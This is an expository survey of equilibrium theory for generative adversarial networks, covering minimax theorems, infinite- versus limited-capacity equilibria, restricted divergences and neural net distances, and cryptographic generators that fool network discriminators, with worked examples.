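# Infinite-capacity and parametrised equilibria in adversarial learning

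## Games over functions and games over network weights

Adversarial learning is a branch of machine learning in which two models train against each other, one to raise a number and the other to lower it. Engineers have used it to train image generators, classifiers that resist tampered inputs, and programs that play Go and poker. The theory comes from game theory, and its cleanest results concern players who may choose any function or any probability distribution. In practice, the players are neural networks, which are functions that alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear step. Each network has a fixed number of adjustable entries, called weights. Some results for unrestricted players also hold for networks, but others fail, sometimes in games small enough to solve by hand.

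### Payoffs, values and equilibria

A two-player zero-sum game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a payoff φ(w, θ). One player picks w to maximize the payoff and the other picks θ to minimize it, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

If the minimising player commits first, the opponent will play its best reply, so the minimising player does best to choose the θ with the smallest worst-case payoff. The resulting payoff is the minimax, min over θ of max over w. If the maximising player commits first, the result is the maximin, max over w of min over θ. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the minimax is always at least as large as the maximin. The difference between them is the order-of-play gap. When the gap is zero, the common payoff is the value of the game.

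An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) is a pair (w*, θ*) from which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy:

φ(w, θ*) ≤ φ(w*, θ*) ≤ φ(w*, θ) for all w and θ.

If neither player can gain more than some small ε by switching strategy alone, the pair is an ε-approximate equilibrium. A game with an equilibrium always has a value, so a positive gap between the min-max and max-min values rules out an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has such a gap when players use pure strategies, which are single fixed choices, because whoever shows a hand first loses. A mixed strategy is a random draw among several choices. A player who draws each of the three hands with equal probability can announce this strategy without giving the opponent an advantage. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies always close the gap when both players have finitely many choices.

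Most machine-learning arguments lean on a more general theorem. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that minimax equals maximin under these conditions:

- Both strategy sets are convex, meaning that with any two strategies a set also contains every blend of them.
- At least one of the sets is compact (roughly, bounded and containing its own limits).
- The payoff is concave in the maximising player's strategy and convex in the minimising player's. Blending two strategies then does a player no harm compared with the same blend of their two payoffs.
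- The payoff is semicontinuous in each strategy, so that a sequence of good strategies cannot have a limit that scores worse.

Sion weakened the third condition slightly, to quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity, but the fourth cannot be dropped. In a counterexample of Sion's, each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the maximiser picks a number below 1/2 and the minimiser picks exactly 0, or if the maximiser picks 1/2 or more and the minimiser picks exactly 1. Otherwise it is 1. The minimiser can force a payoff of 0 by moving second, but the maximiser can force a payoff of 1 if the minimiser moves first. The game therefore has no value, even though both strategy sets are compact and convex.

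If both sets are compact, the theorem gives an equilibrium as well as a value. If only one is compact, the value still exists, but the player with the non-compact set may be able to approach it but not attain it.

### The GAN with unlimited players

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed the design that made adversarial training popular, the generative adversarial network or GAN. A generator turns random noise into samples, and so defines a distribution q. A discriminator D receives a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the data distribution p and not from the generator. The payoff is

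V(D, q) = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))],

where E_p is the average over data and E_q the average over generated samples. The discriminator maximises, the generator minimises.

Their analysis assumes both players have infinite capacity, so D can be any function with values between 0 and 1, and q can be any density. The game then has an explicit solution.

Fix q and look for the best discriminator. The payoff is the integral over x of p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)), and since D is free at every point, each x is a separate small problem. An expression a log y + b log(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which vanishes at y = a/(a + b). The best discriminator is therefore

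D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Where data are three times as dense as generated samples, for instance, it outputs 3/4.

Now put D* back into the payoff. Write m = (p + q)/2 for the even mixture of the two distributions. Then D* = p/(2m) and 1 − D* = q/(2m), and each logarithm gives up a log 2:

V(D*, q) = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of two densities, taken under the first. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is half the sum of the two KL terms. It ranges from 0, when p and q coincide, to log 2, when they do not overlap.

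The generator's best choice is therefore q = p, which lowers the payoff to −log 4, about −1.386, and makes the best discriminator output 1/2 everywhere. The value is the same if the discriminator moves first, since by always outputting 1/2 it guarantees a payoff of log ½ + log ½ = −log 4 against every generator. So minimax and maximin are equal, as the survey *Game of GANs* (2021) also records, and the pair (q = p, D = 1/2) is an equilibrium.

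The derivation does not depend on the logarithm. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) recounts that there is a whole family of suitable payoffs, one for each convex function f with f(1) = 0, and that an unconstrained discriminator turns each of them into the minimisation of a corresponding "f-divergence" between p and q. The derivation does require that D can be set separately at every point. Theorists still start from this kind of formulation. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026), for example, has the players choose from classes of measurable functions and uses half the payoff above, so −log 2 replaces −log 4.

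Goodfellow and colleagues argued that training converges to this solution. Their argument assumes that both players have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum against the current generator at every step, and that each update moves the distribution q itself by a small amount in a direction that lowers V(D*, q). For a fixed D, the payoff is linear in q. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so small downhill steps in the space of distributions end at the only minimum, q = p.

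Actual training meets none of these assumptions exactly. The published algorithm alternates k gradient steps for the discriminator with one for the generator, because optimising the discriminator fully each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. The experiments used k = 1. The generator's steps change its weights, and so change q only indirectly. The paper states that "the proofs do not apply" in this case, and justifies using networks anyway by their performance in practice. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) repeats the point and explains that the results depend on convexity.

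Early in training the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, and log(1 − D) is then nearly flat. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator maximise log D on its own samples instead of minimising log(1 − D). This gives stronger gradients and the same fixed point, but the two players' objectives no longer sum to zero.

### The Wasserstein payoff

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, dropped the logarithms. Their payoff is

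E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x)],

and the discriminator f (they call it a critic) may be any 1-Lipschitz function, one whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. By a classical result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the largest payoff such an f can reach is the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance between p and q: the least total cost of reshaping one distribution into the other, where cost is mass times distance moved. With unlimited players the solution is again q = p, now with value 0 and a constant discriminator.

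Wasserstein GAN uses an example of parallel lines to show why it replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. The data lie uniformly on a vertical segment, and the generator produces the same segment shifted sideways by θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ other than 0, so its slope there is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the generator's segment. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which has a usable slope everywhere except at θ = 0.

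Arjovsky and colleagues also had to replace functions with networks, because no computer can search all 1-Lipschitz functions. If the networks are all K-Lipschitz for some constant K, and one of them attains the maximum, the result is the true distance up to a constant factor. They called the second condition "a pretty strong assumption". To keep K finite, they clipped every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. A discriminator from a fixed class of networks measures a different quantity, the neural net distance, which is the largest difference in average output between the two distributions for any network in the class.

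### What convexity holds for, and what it does not

Blending two discriminators means averaging their outputs at each point, and blending two generated distributions means flipping a coin to choose which one to sample from. With these definitions, the GAN payoff is concave in D and linear in q, and the Wasserstein payoff is linear in both, so both payoffs have the shape that Sion's theorem requires. If the samples come from a compact space, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the set of all distributions on that space is convex and compact. Sion's theorem then applies to the Wasserstein game between all distributions and all 1-Lipschitz functions.

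But when training changes networks' weights, it does not blend the networks in either of these ways. The two-point game, which will serve as a running example, shows the difference. Its data are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and its payoff is the discriminator's average output on data minus its average output on generated samples.

Suppose the data are −1 and +1 with equal probability, and one generator always outputs −1 while another always outputs +1. An equal mixture of their distributions reproduces the data distribution exactly, but averaging their outputs gives a generator that always produces 0, which never occurs in the data. If the discriminator has D(−1) = D(1) = 1 and D(0) = −1, its payoff is 0 against each original generator and 2 against the averaged one. When the generator's single weight is the number it outputs, a payoff convex in that weight could be at most 0 for the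 averaged generator. The payoff is therefore not convex in the weight, although it is linear in the generated distribution.

Something similar happens with the discriminator. Let D(x) = max(0, wx), a network with a single ReLU unit. With w = 1 or w = −1, it scores 1/2 against the generator that always outputs 0. At the midpoint between those weights, w = 0, it scores 0. The pointwise average of the two functions is |x|/2, which still scores 1/2, but no network with a single ReLU unit can compute it, because such a network is flat on at least one side of its kink.

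Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) based their analysis in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* on this split between models (the functions and distributions that networks represent) and parameters (the weights that encode them). A payoff that is convex-concave in the models but not in the weights can be said to have hidden convexity. This property is common and also holds for self-play, where the payoff is the probability that one policy beats another. Gidel and colleagues call an equilibrium infinite-capacity if the players may choose any function or distribution. In a limited-capacity equilibrium, the players choose from those that networks of a given size can represent, or from averages and mixtures of these.

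Hidden convexity would be enough for Sion's theorem if the set of available models were convex, but that set generally isn't. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) shows that the set of functions a fixed architecture can compute, with a set number of layers and of units in each, is not convex for any commonly used activation function. For many of these activation functions, including ReLU, the set remains non-convex even after adding every function within a distance r of it, however large r is. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the set as star-shaped: a straight line from any network function to a constant function stays inside the set, while a line between two arbitrary network functions usually leaves it.

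Compactness is easier to obtain than convexity. The set of functions that networks of a fixed size can compute is often not closed, so a sequence of networks can approach a function that no network of that size computes, while their weights grow without limit. Bounding the weights removes this problem, as Petersen and colleagues show, but it doesn't make the set convex.

Mixed strategies offer an obvious way round, since players who draw their networks at random are back in von Neumann's setting. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, pointed out why this does not settle the matter: practitioners train one generator and one discriminator, so the equilibrium they need is a pure one. (Small mixtures, and wider networks that imitate them, can repair a good deal.)

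### The two-point game, solved

Suppose the discriminator can be any function with values in [−1, 1] and the generator can produce any distribution. The payoff is 0 whenever the generator reproduces the data, and also whenever the discriminator is constant. So the value of the game is 0, reached when the generator reproduces the data.

If the generator can instead produce only a single point, −1 or +1, the payoff depends on the discriminator only through the difference δ = D(1) − D(−1), which lies between −2 and 2. The payoff is −δ/2 if the generator chooses +1 and δ/2 if it chooses −1. When the generator commits first, the discriminator gives the other point the higher score, and the payoff is 1. When the discriminator commits first, the generator chooses whichever point scores higher and the payoff is −|δ|/2, so the discriminator does best by setting δ = 0, which gives a payoff of 0. The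 minimax value is 1 and the maximin value is 0, so no pure equilibrium exists. If the players take turns making best replies, the generator alternates between the two points forever. Arora and colleagues give an earlier example of the same kind, with three data points on a circle and a generator that can produce only one point, in which best replies never settle. If the generator can choose between −1 and +1 at random with equal probability, the value returns to 0.

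Restricting the discriminator causes a different problem, because a generator can then be in equilibrium without matching the data. If any generator is allowed again, but the discriminator must have the form D(x) = wx with |w| at most 1, the payoff is −w times the mean of the generated samples, since the data average to zero. The payoff is therefore 0 for every generator with mean zero, including the one that always outputs 0. That generator and w = 0 form an equilibrium with the same value as the unrestricted game. Yet an unrestricted discriminator would score 2 against this generator, the highest payoff possible, by outputting 1 on the data and −1 at zero. Even the 1-Lipschitz function |x| would score 1.

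Reducing the discriminator's capacity can give a game a pure equilibrium that it otherwise lacks. Let the one-point generator pick any number g between −1 and 1. Against all bounded discriminators the gap is still 1, so there is no pure equilibrium. Against the discriminators wx, the payoff is −wg, which is linear in each weight, and the weights range over a convex and compact set. Sion's theorem therefore applies directly to the weights, and w = 0, g = 0 is a pure equilibrium. At this equilibrium the generator matches only the mean of the data.

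### Existence, meaning and training

Proving that a game played by networks has an equilibrium therefore doesn't establish what that equilibrium implies about the data. Gidel and colleagues argue that the limited-capacity notion is more reasonable for complicated games, because an infinite-capacity generator for images would have to represent the distribution of real-world images exactly, which it seems unrealistic to expect any limited player to find. Their point about feasibility is fair, but the generator stuck at 0 is also a limited-capacity equilibrium, so reaching such an equilibrium doesn't guarantee good samples.

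Even when the players' strategy sets contain an equilibrium, training may not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) draws a similar distinction for deep learning in general, between what networks can represent, what gradient methods reach, and how well the result performs on unseen data. Arora and colleagues extended their circle example so that the generator has three points to place, enough to match the data exactly, and the discriminator has three movable bumps. This game has an equilibrium in which both players put their three points on the three data points. But if all three generator points start in the same place, best replies keep them together, and in every round the whole cluster jumps to the neighbourhood of a different data point.

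## What a restricted discriminator can and cannot tell apart

Even when unlimited data gives exact averages, a discriminator cannot separate two distributions if every function in its class has the same average under both. In the two-point game, for example, the discriminators wx cannot distinguish the data from a generator that always outputs 0. How much a class of networks misses depends on its functions and on the distributions the generator can produce.

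### Restricted distances and divergences

Suppose the discriminator in the Wasserstein payoff must come from a class F of networks, and that F contains −f whenever it contains f. Its best payoff against a given generator is then the neural net distance

d_F(p, q) = sup over f in F of |E_p[f] − E_q[f]|,

where sup is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if no function attains it. Statisticians call any distance of this form an integral probability metric. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, credit the network version to Arora and colleagues. For the logarithmic payoff, Zhao uses a similar quantity: the best payoff that a discriminator in the class can reach, plus log 4, so that a discriminator that always outputs 1/2 scores 0.

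The f-divergences have a restricted form too. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence D_f(p, q) is the average of f(p/q) over generated samples. It also equals the supremum of E_p[h] − E_q[f*(h)] over all bounded functions h, where f*(t) = sup over u of (ut − f(u)) is the convex conjugate of f. Liu and Chaudhuri (2018), in *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs*, let h range only over a class H:

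D_{f,H}(p, q) = sup over h in H of (E_p[h] − E_q[f*(h)]).

For the KL divergence, f(u) = u log u and f*(t) = e^(t−1), and the best unrestricted h is 1 + log(p/q).

A supremum over a smaller class cannot be larger, so restricting the discriminator lowers the payoff against each generator or leaves it unchanged. The lower bound on the payoff stays the same if the class contains a suitable constant. In the KL case, the constant h = 1 gives a payoff of 1 − e^0 = 0 against every generator, so the payoff cannot fall below 0. In a realisable game, where some generator reproduces the data exactly, that generator still reaches 0, but others may now reach it too. If no generator can reproduce the data, the restriction can change which generator is best.

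The restricted divergence is no larger than the full divergence, and also no larger than d_H, the distance that the same class defines. The second bound holds because taking u = 1 in the definition of the conjugate gives f*(t) ≥ t, so E_p[h] − E_q[f*(h)] is at most E_p[h] − E_q[h]. A smaller value can be an advantage when the full divergence is infinite. In the example of parallel lines, the KL divergence is infinite for every shift θ other than 0, but if h must be L-Lipschitz, the restricted divergence is L|θ|, which shrinks as the generator's segment approaches the data. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the same effect for data on isolated points and a generator that spreads its samples continuously, where the full divergence can be infinite while the payoff for a network discriminator stays finite.

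Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, worked out how the best discriminator behaves as L grows, including when the two distributions have no points in common. By an earlier theorem, the restricted divergence tends to the full one as L goes to infinity, and for very small L it is approximately L times the Wasserstein distance. Pinto and Birmpa suggest starting training with a small L and raising it as the generator improves, though they have not shown that this makes training more efficient.

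### Matching averages

Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, asked which generators are optimal when the discriminator is restricted. Their simplest case is the linear f-GAN, whose discriminators are weighted sums of fixed features ψ_1(x), …, ψ_n(x) plus a constant. If the generator can produce any distribution, then whichever f the payoff uses, the optimal distributions are exactly those that match the data's average for every feature.

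It is easy to see why matching the averages is enough. If E_p[h] = E_q[h] for every h in the class, then the payoff is E_q[h − f*(h)], which is never positive because f*(t) ≥ t. The converse is more surprising, since the f* term might be expected to hide a small mismatch. Take the KL case and move slightly away from the constant discriminator, to h = 1 + εg for some combination g of the features. The payoff is

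E_p[1 + εg] − E_q[e^(εg)] ≈ ε(E_p[g] − E_q[g]) − (ε²/2) E_q[g²].

The gain from a mismatch is proportional to ε, while the loss is proportional to ε², so if the averages of g differ, a small enough ε with the right sign gives a positive payoff.

Liu and colleagues extended the result to networks by fixing all the weights except those in the last layer. This leaves a linear f-GAN whose features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the full network's payoff is the supremum over all such linear games. The optimal generators are therefore exactly the distributions that no network in the class can distinguish from the data by its average output. The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, a last layer that is linear with an added constant, and a conjugate f* that is finite everywhere, as it is for KL.

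Liu and colleagues also proved that if the samples come from a compact space and the payoff approaches its minimum, the generators approach the set of optimal distributions. The payoff is the same for every distribution in that set, so minimising it does not favour the data distribution over the others.

### An intermediate distribution

When a generator cannot match every average, the size of the restricted payoff starts to matter. Liu and Chaudhuri found a formula for it:

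D_{f,H}(p, q) = inf over p′ of { D_f(p′, q) + sup over h in H of (E_p[h] − E_{p′}[h]) }.

Here inf is the smallest value or the limit that the values approach, and p′ can be any probability distribution. The formula divides the difference between generator and data into two parts, the full divergence from the generator to p′ and the discriminator class's own distance from p′ to the data. The best p′ minimises their sum.

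One half of the formula, that the left side is never larger than the right, holds for any class. For every h in the class and every p′, the payoff E_p[h] − E_q[f*(h)] is the sum of E_p[h] − E_{p′}[h], which is at most the class's distance between p and p′, and E_{p′}[h] − E_q[f*(h)], which is at most the full divergence of p′ from q. Choosing p′ = p or p′ = q gives the two upper bounds above.

Equality requires H to be convex and closed under adding constants. In the KL case, closure lets the discriminator add the best constant to h, which turns the payoff into E_p[h] − log E_q[e^h]. The term −log E_q[e^h] is the smallest value of KL(p′‖q) − E_{p′}[h] over all p′, so the discriminator's best payoff is a supremum over h of an infimum over p′. This is a zero-sum game whose payoff is linear in h and convex in p′. If H is convex, a minimax theorem of Ky Fan, closely related to Sion's, allows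 the supremum and infimum to be swapped, which gives the formula.

In *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, Farnia and Tse (2018) derived the same kind of duality and applied it to the original GAN. If the discriminators form a linear space, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the nearest distribution that shares the data's averages. If the discriminator's output before its final sigmoid must be 1-Lipschitz, the generator minimises a hybrid, defined as the smallest sum of a Wasserstein distance to an intermediate distribution and a Jensen–Shannon divergence from there. For the parallel lines, this hybrid is at most |θ|, so unlike the plain Jensen–Shannon divergence, it goes to zero as the lines approach each other.

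The work of Petersen and colleagues implies that network classes generally violate the convexity condition. For such a class, the right side of the formula is the payoff that the discriminator could reach by averaging several networks, and a single network's payoff may be lower. Farnia and Tse calculated that if each network is L-Lipschitz with outputs between −M and M, and inputs have k dimensions and length at most R, then an equally weighted average of about M²k log(LR/ε)/ε² networks can come within ε of any weighted average. Averaging can change the size of the payoff, but it cannot separate two distributions if every single network has the same average output on both.

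### Between maximum likelihood and moments

Liu and Chaudhuri used their formula to compare GANs with two classical ways of fitting a distribution. Maximum likelihood picks the generator under which the data are most probable, which amounts to minimising KL(p‖q). The method of moments picks the generator whose feature averages are closest to the data's. In a linear KL-GAN whose vector of feature coefficients has length at most R, the generator instead minimises

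inf over p′ of { R · ‖E_p[ψ] − E_{p′}[ψ]‖ + KL(p′‖q) }.

If R is very small, mismatched averages carry little penalty, the best p′ is close to q, and the result approaches the method of moments. If R is unlimited, p′ must match the data's averages exactly, and the generator minimises its KL divergence from the nearest such distribution. This is maximum likelihood only if the features are rich enough that only p has those averages.

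The three methods can give quite different answers when the generator cannot reproduce the data. For example, suppose the data are +0.707 or −0.707 with equal probability, so the average of x² is 1/2. The generator produces a normal distribution with mean 1 and adjustable variance, and the only feature is x².

- Maximum likelihood sets the variance to the average squared distance of the data from 1, which is 1.5.
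- The generated average of x² is 1 plus the variance, which is always too high, so the method of moments shrinks the variance to 0.
- The linear KL-GAN with unlimited coefficients chooses a variance of 0.5. The intermediate distribution p′ is normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, which gives x² the required average of 1/2.

The theorem assumes bounded features, but calculating the payoff directly gives the same answer here. If the generator could match the data exactly, that match would be a solution under all three methods. When it can't, the methods differ in which aspects of the data the generator fails to match.

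### A fair coin against a normal distribution

Two distributions can have a few averages in common and still differ greatly. Suppose the discriminator has the features x and x², the data follow a standard normal distribution, and the generator outputs −1 or +1 with equal probability. Under both distributions, x has mean 0 and x² has mean 1. Every discriminator of the form ax + bx² + c therefore has the same mean under both, so the neural net distance and every restricted f-divergence are 0.

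Yet the two distributions do not overlap, because a normal sample equals exactly −1 or +1 with probability zero. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore log 2, the largest possible. Their Wasserstein distance is about 0.535, the average of ||x| − 1| over normal samples, which is how far each sample x moves if it goes to whichever of −1 and +1 has the same sign. No other way of matching the distributions has a smaller average, because the function ||x| − 1| is 1-Lipschitz and its averages under the two distributions differ by this same amount.

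Adding x³ to the features would not help, since its average is 0 under both distributions by symmetry. Adding x⁴ would, because its average is 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal. But a slightly more complicated generator can match that average too.

| Distribution | Average of x² | Average of x⁴ | Average of x⁶ | Wasserstein distance to the normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1, probability 1/2 each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.535 |
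| 0 with probability 2/3, −√3 or +√3 with probability 1/6 each | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.443 |
| Standard normal | 1 | 3 | 15 | 0 |

With the right positions and probabilities, n points match the first 2n − 1 moments of the normal distribution, so a discriminator restricted to a finite list of powers cannot rule out every wrong generator. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the n-point distribution and the normal is log 2 for every n.

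A single adjustable unit does better here than a list of fixed powers. The function max(0, x) has an average of 0.5 for the coin and 0.399 for the normal, so it separates them by about 0.1. In *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved a general result for distributions on a ball of radius 1. If each discriminator is one ReLU unit, max(0, θ·x + μ), with θ any direction of length 1 and μ any number between −1 and 1, the resulting distance is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. This holds because the averages for all values of μ in a fixed direction determine the distribution of the data in that direction, and the distributions in all directions determine the original.

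### From zero distance to small distance

In practice, training gets the payoff close to its minimum without reaching it exactly, so a guarantee that applies only when the restricted distance is exactly zero is of limited use. Park and colleagues also bound how far apart two distributions can be when their restricted distance is small. For test functions about as smooth as Lipschitz functions, the largest difference in averages is at most a constant times the ReLU distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3), where d is the dimension of the data. In 97 dimensions the power is 1/50, so even a ReLU distance of 10^(−50) guarantees only that the difference is at most a tenth of the constant, which itself depends on the dimension. The bound becomes proportional to the ReLU distance only for much smoother test functions, with more than (d + 3)/2 derivatives. It is a worst-case bound, and the difference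 may be far smaller for particular pairs of distributions.

Enlarging the discriminator is the obvious remedy. If every function in some benchmark class lies within δ of a network at every point, replacing the function by the network changes its average under each distribution by at most δ, so the benchmark distance is at most the neural net distance plus 2δ. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) treats this approximation error as a separate term in the total error of a GAN. If the benchmark class is all 1-Lipschitz functions, a small δ would make the neural net distance nearly equal to the Wasserstein distance.

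Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, note that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any Lipschitz function if it has exponentially many units. They showed that a discriminator of polynomial size, meaning a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of the dimension, is not enough if a standard assumption in cryptography is true. There was some reason to expect otherwise, because the generator also has polynomial size and a discriminator might only have needed to be somewhat larger to find its errors.

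### Generators built from cryptography

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the usual definition: a deterministic map from n bits to m bits, with m greater than n, whose outputs no test in a chosen class can distinguish from uniformly random strings with more than a small advantage. The advantage is the difference between the test's average results on the two kinds of string. A generator that meets this definition is said to "fool" the class.

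Chen and colleagues assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. Each output bit of such a generator depends on a fixed number k of seed bits, however long the seed is. Specifically, they assume that some family of these generators stretches m bits to at least m^c bits, for a constant c above 1, and that any polynomial-size Boolean circuit's advantage in telling the output from uniformly random bits shrinks faster than any inverse power of m. No one has proved this, but Chen and colleagues point out that several broad families of attack provably fail against the leading candidate, and that cryptographers have relied on the assumption for other major constructions.

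The construction uses a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits. A ReLU network of constant size can therefore compute each output bit. Together, these networks map m random bits to d bits, with d much larger than m. They can produce at most 2^m of the 2^d possible strings, so their output distribution is far from uniform in Wasserstein distance.

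No network discriminator of polynomial size can exploit this. Suppose one did, so that its average outputs on real and generated strings differed by at least some inverse power of d. Its outputs are concentrated enough that, for some threshold, the probability of exceeding it would also differ noticeably between the two kinds of string. A Boolean circuit of polynomial size can evaluate the network and compare its output with the threshold, so such a circuit would break the pseudorandom generator, contrary to the assumption.

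To get continuous outputs, Chen and colleagues group the bits into blocks and read each block as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. This operation is linear, and its results look uniform on a cube. They then apply a network H to these results, so that the outputs imitate the distribution H produces from truly uniform inputs. If a discriminator could tell the imitation from the target, combining it with H and the block-reading step would give a discriminator that could tell pseudorandom bits from random ones.

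GANs normally start from Gaussian noise rather than bits. A steep ramp made of two ReLU units converts each Gaussian number to −1 or +1, except when the number is very close to 0. The ramp can be steep enough that these exceptions hardly matter.

The theorem combines these steps. Let the target be the output distribution of a ReLU network H of constant depth, polynomial size and polynomial Lipschitz constant, fed with uniform noise. Assume also that the target is diverse, which means that no distribution on at most 2^m points comes within some constant Wasserstein distance of it. If local pseudorandom generators exist, there is a generator with m Gaussian inputs, constant depth and polynomial size such that

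- its Wasserstein distance from the target is at least a constant, and
- no ReLU discriminator of polynomial size, depth and Lipschitz constant separates it from the target by more than an inverse polynomial, which can be made as small as desired by choosing the generator accordingly.

The game in this theorem is realisable, since H reproduces the target exactly. The theorem assumes local pseudorandom generators so that the discriminators can be far deeper and larger than the generator. An ordinary pseudorandom generator, written as a network, could have a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with its depth, and it would be less surprising if discriminators whose Lipschitz constants could not grow this way failed against it.

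Chen and colleagues call diversity a mild condition. They prove it for the uniform distribution on a cube and for typical random networks whose layers each widen by at least 10%, and they argue that realistic image distributions satisfy it because they do not cluster around a few images. But the theorem requires more than that. The target must be far from every distribution on 2^m points, and 2^m is very large when the seed is long.

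### Why the result is conditional

An unconditional proof that some generator fools all these discriminators would be better, but Chen and colleagues showed that even a much weaker result would settle hard questions about Boolean circuits. If an explicit generator stretches m uniform numbers to a constant times m log m numbers, and provably fools ReLU discriminators of constant depth and barely more than linear size, then it yields a pseudorandom generator for bits that fools threshold circuits of similar size. Each gate in a threshold circuit compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

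These circuits cannot decide whether a given string is an output of such a generator, because a circuit that answered correctly much more than half the time, on an even mixture of outputs and random strings, would distinguish the two. By an earlier theorem in circuit complexity, a strong enough result of this type would separate the class TC⁰ (threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size) from NC¹ (circuits of logarithmic depth with ordinary gates). The paper's title includes "probably" because that separation was open when the paper appeared, and the best lower bounds for TC⁰ had barely improved in two decades.

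Chen and colleagues also experimented with a candidate that the cryptographer Oded Goldreich proposed. It computes each output bit from five randomly chosen seed bits by multiplying three of them together, then multiplying the result by the logical AND of the other two. The seed had 50 bits and the output 200, and the real data were uniformly random 200-bit strings. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. On test data, the loss of all four stayed above that of a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, so none had learned anything useful.

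Ordinary training did not find a distinguishing network of these sizes in the experiment, but this does not prove that none exists. With a seed this short, a distinguishing procedure certainly exists. One could try all 2^50 seeds, about 10^15, and check whether any of them produces the string. A random string would pass with a probability of at most 2^(−150).

The authors give two reasons the theorem might matter less in practice. First, it concerns a specially built generator, and gradient training is unlikely to find one like it. Second, if no polynomial-time procedure can tell generated samples from real ones, then people and programs that use the samples should not notice a difference either, so Wasserstein distance may be too strict a goal. *Defensive Generation* (2026) aims for indistinguishability from the outset. It presents an efficient procedure for building outcome models that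 cannot be told apart from the observed data by a class of tests fixed in advance. Earlier methods either handled only yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through the tests one by one.

This defence works for pseudorandom generators because they fool every efficient test, but it does not extend to a generator that fools only the discriminator it trained against. The fair coin is optimal against the features x and x², but anyone who plots its samples or averages x⁴ can easily tell that they are not normal.

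### Generators that a modest discriminator can check

In the results so far, the generator either can produce any distribution or produces one designed to fool the discriminator. Bai, Ma and Risteski considered narrower classes of generators, for which a discriminator only has to separate the distributions that the generator can produce. They say that a discriminator class has restricted approximability for a generator class if, for all pairs of distributions in the generator class, the neural net distance is small exactly when the Wasserstein distance is small, with explicit bounds in both directions. They mostly treat the realisable case, in which the data distribution also belongs to the generator class.

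Normal distributions are the simplest example. Suppose every generator produces a normal distribution with bounded mean and with standard deviations between σ_min and σ_max in every direction. Discriminators with one ReLU unit recover at least a fraction (σ_min/σ_max)/√d of the Wasserstein distance, up to a constant factor. This loss is much milder than in the bound for arbitrary distributions, where the distance is raised to the power 2/(d + 3). The factor √d is unavoidable for Lipschitz discriminators that each depend on the data in only one direction.

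Bai and colleagues have a similar result for exponential families, whose densities are proportional to exp(θ·T(x)) for some fixed list of statistics T. Linear combinations of these statistics suffice as discriminators because, under conditions on the curvature of the family, the neural net distance is within constant factors of the square root of the KL divergence. In one dimension, the normal distributions are an exponential family with statistics x and x². A discriminator therefore needs only these two features if the generator can produce only normal distributions, even though the same features could not separate a coin from a normal distribution.

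For network generators, Bai and colleagues start with invertible ones, in which different inputs always lead to different outputs and the noise has as many dimensions as the data. Such a generator has a density that a formula gives explicitly, and a network with about as many layers as the generator can compute its logarithm. A discriminator of at most two more layers than the generator can therefore compute log p − log q for any two distributions in the class. The difference in its averages is

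E_p[log p − log q] − E_q[log p − log q] = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p).

So if the neural net distance is small, both KL divergences are small, which for these generators implies a small Wasserstein distance. The generator therefore cannot leave out a substantial part of the data, even if the data form exponentially many clusters.

Images probably lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than the space of pixel values, whereas the output of an invertible generator fills the whole space. The KL divergence between distributions on two low-dimensional surfaces is typically infinite. Bai and colleagues therefore blur both distributions with Gaussian noise before comparing them, and choose the amount of noise as part of the optimisation. With a suitable discriminator class, the resulting distance bounds the Wasserstein distance from above for generators that take low-dimensional noise and map different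 inputs to different outputs. The reverse bound is looser and involves the Wasserstein distance to the power 1/6, a factor polynomial in the dimension, and a tiny additional error.

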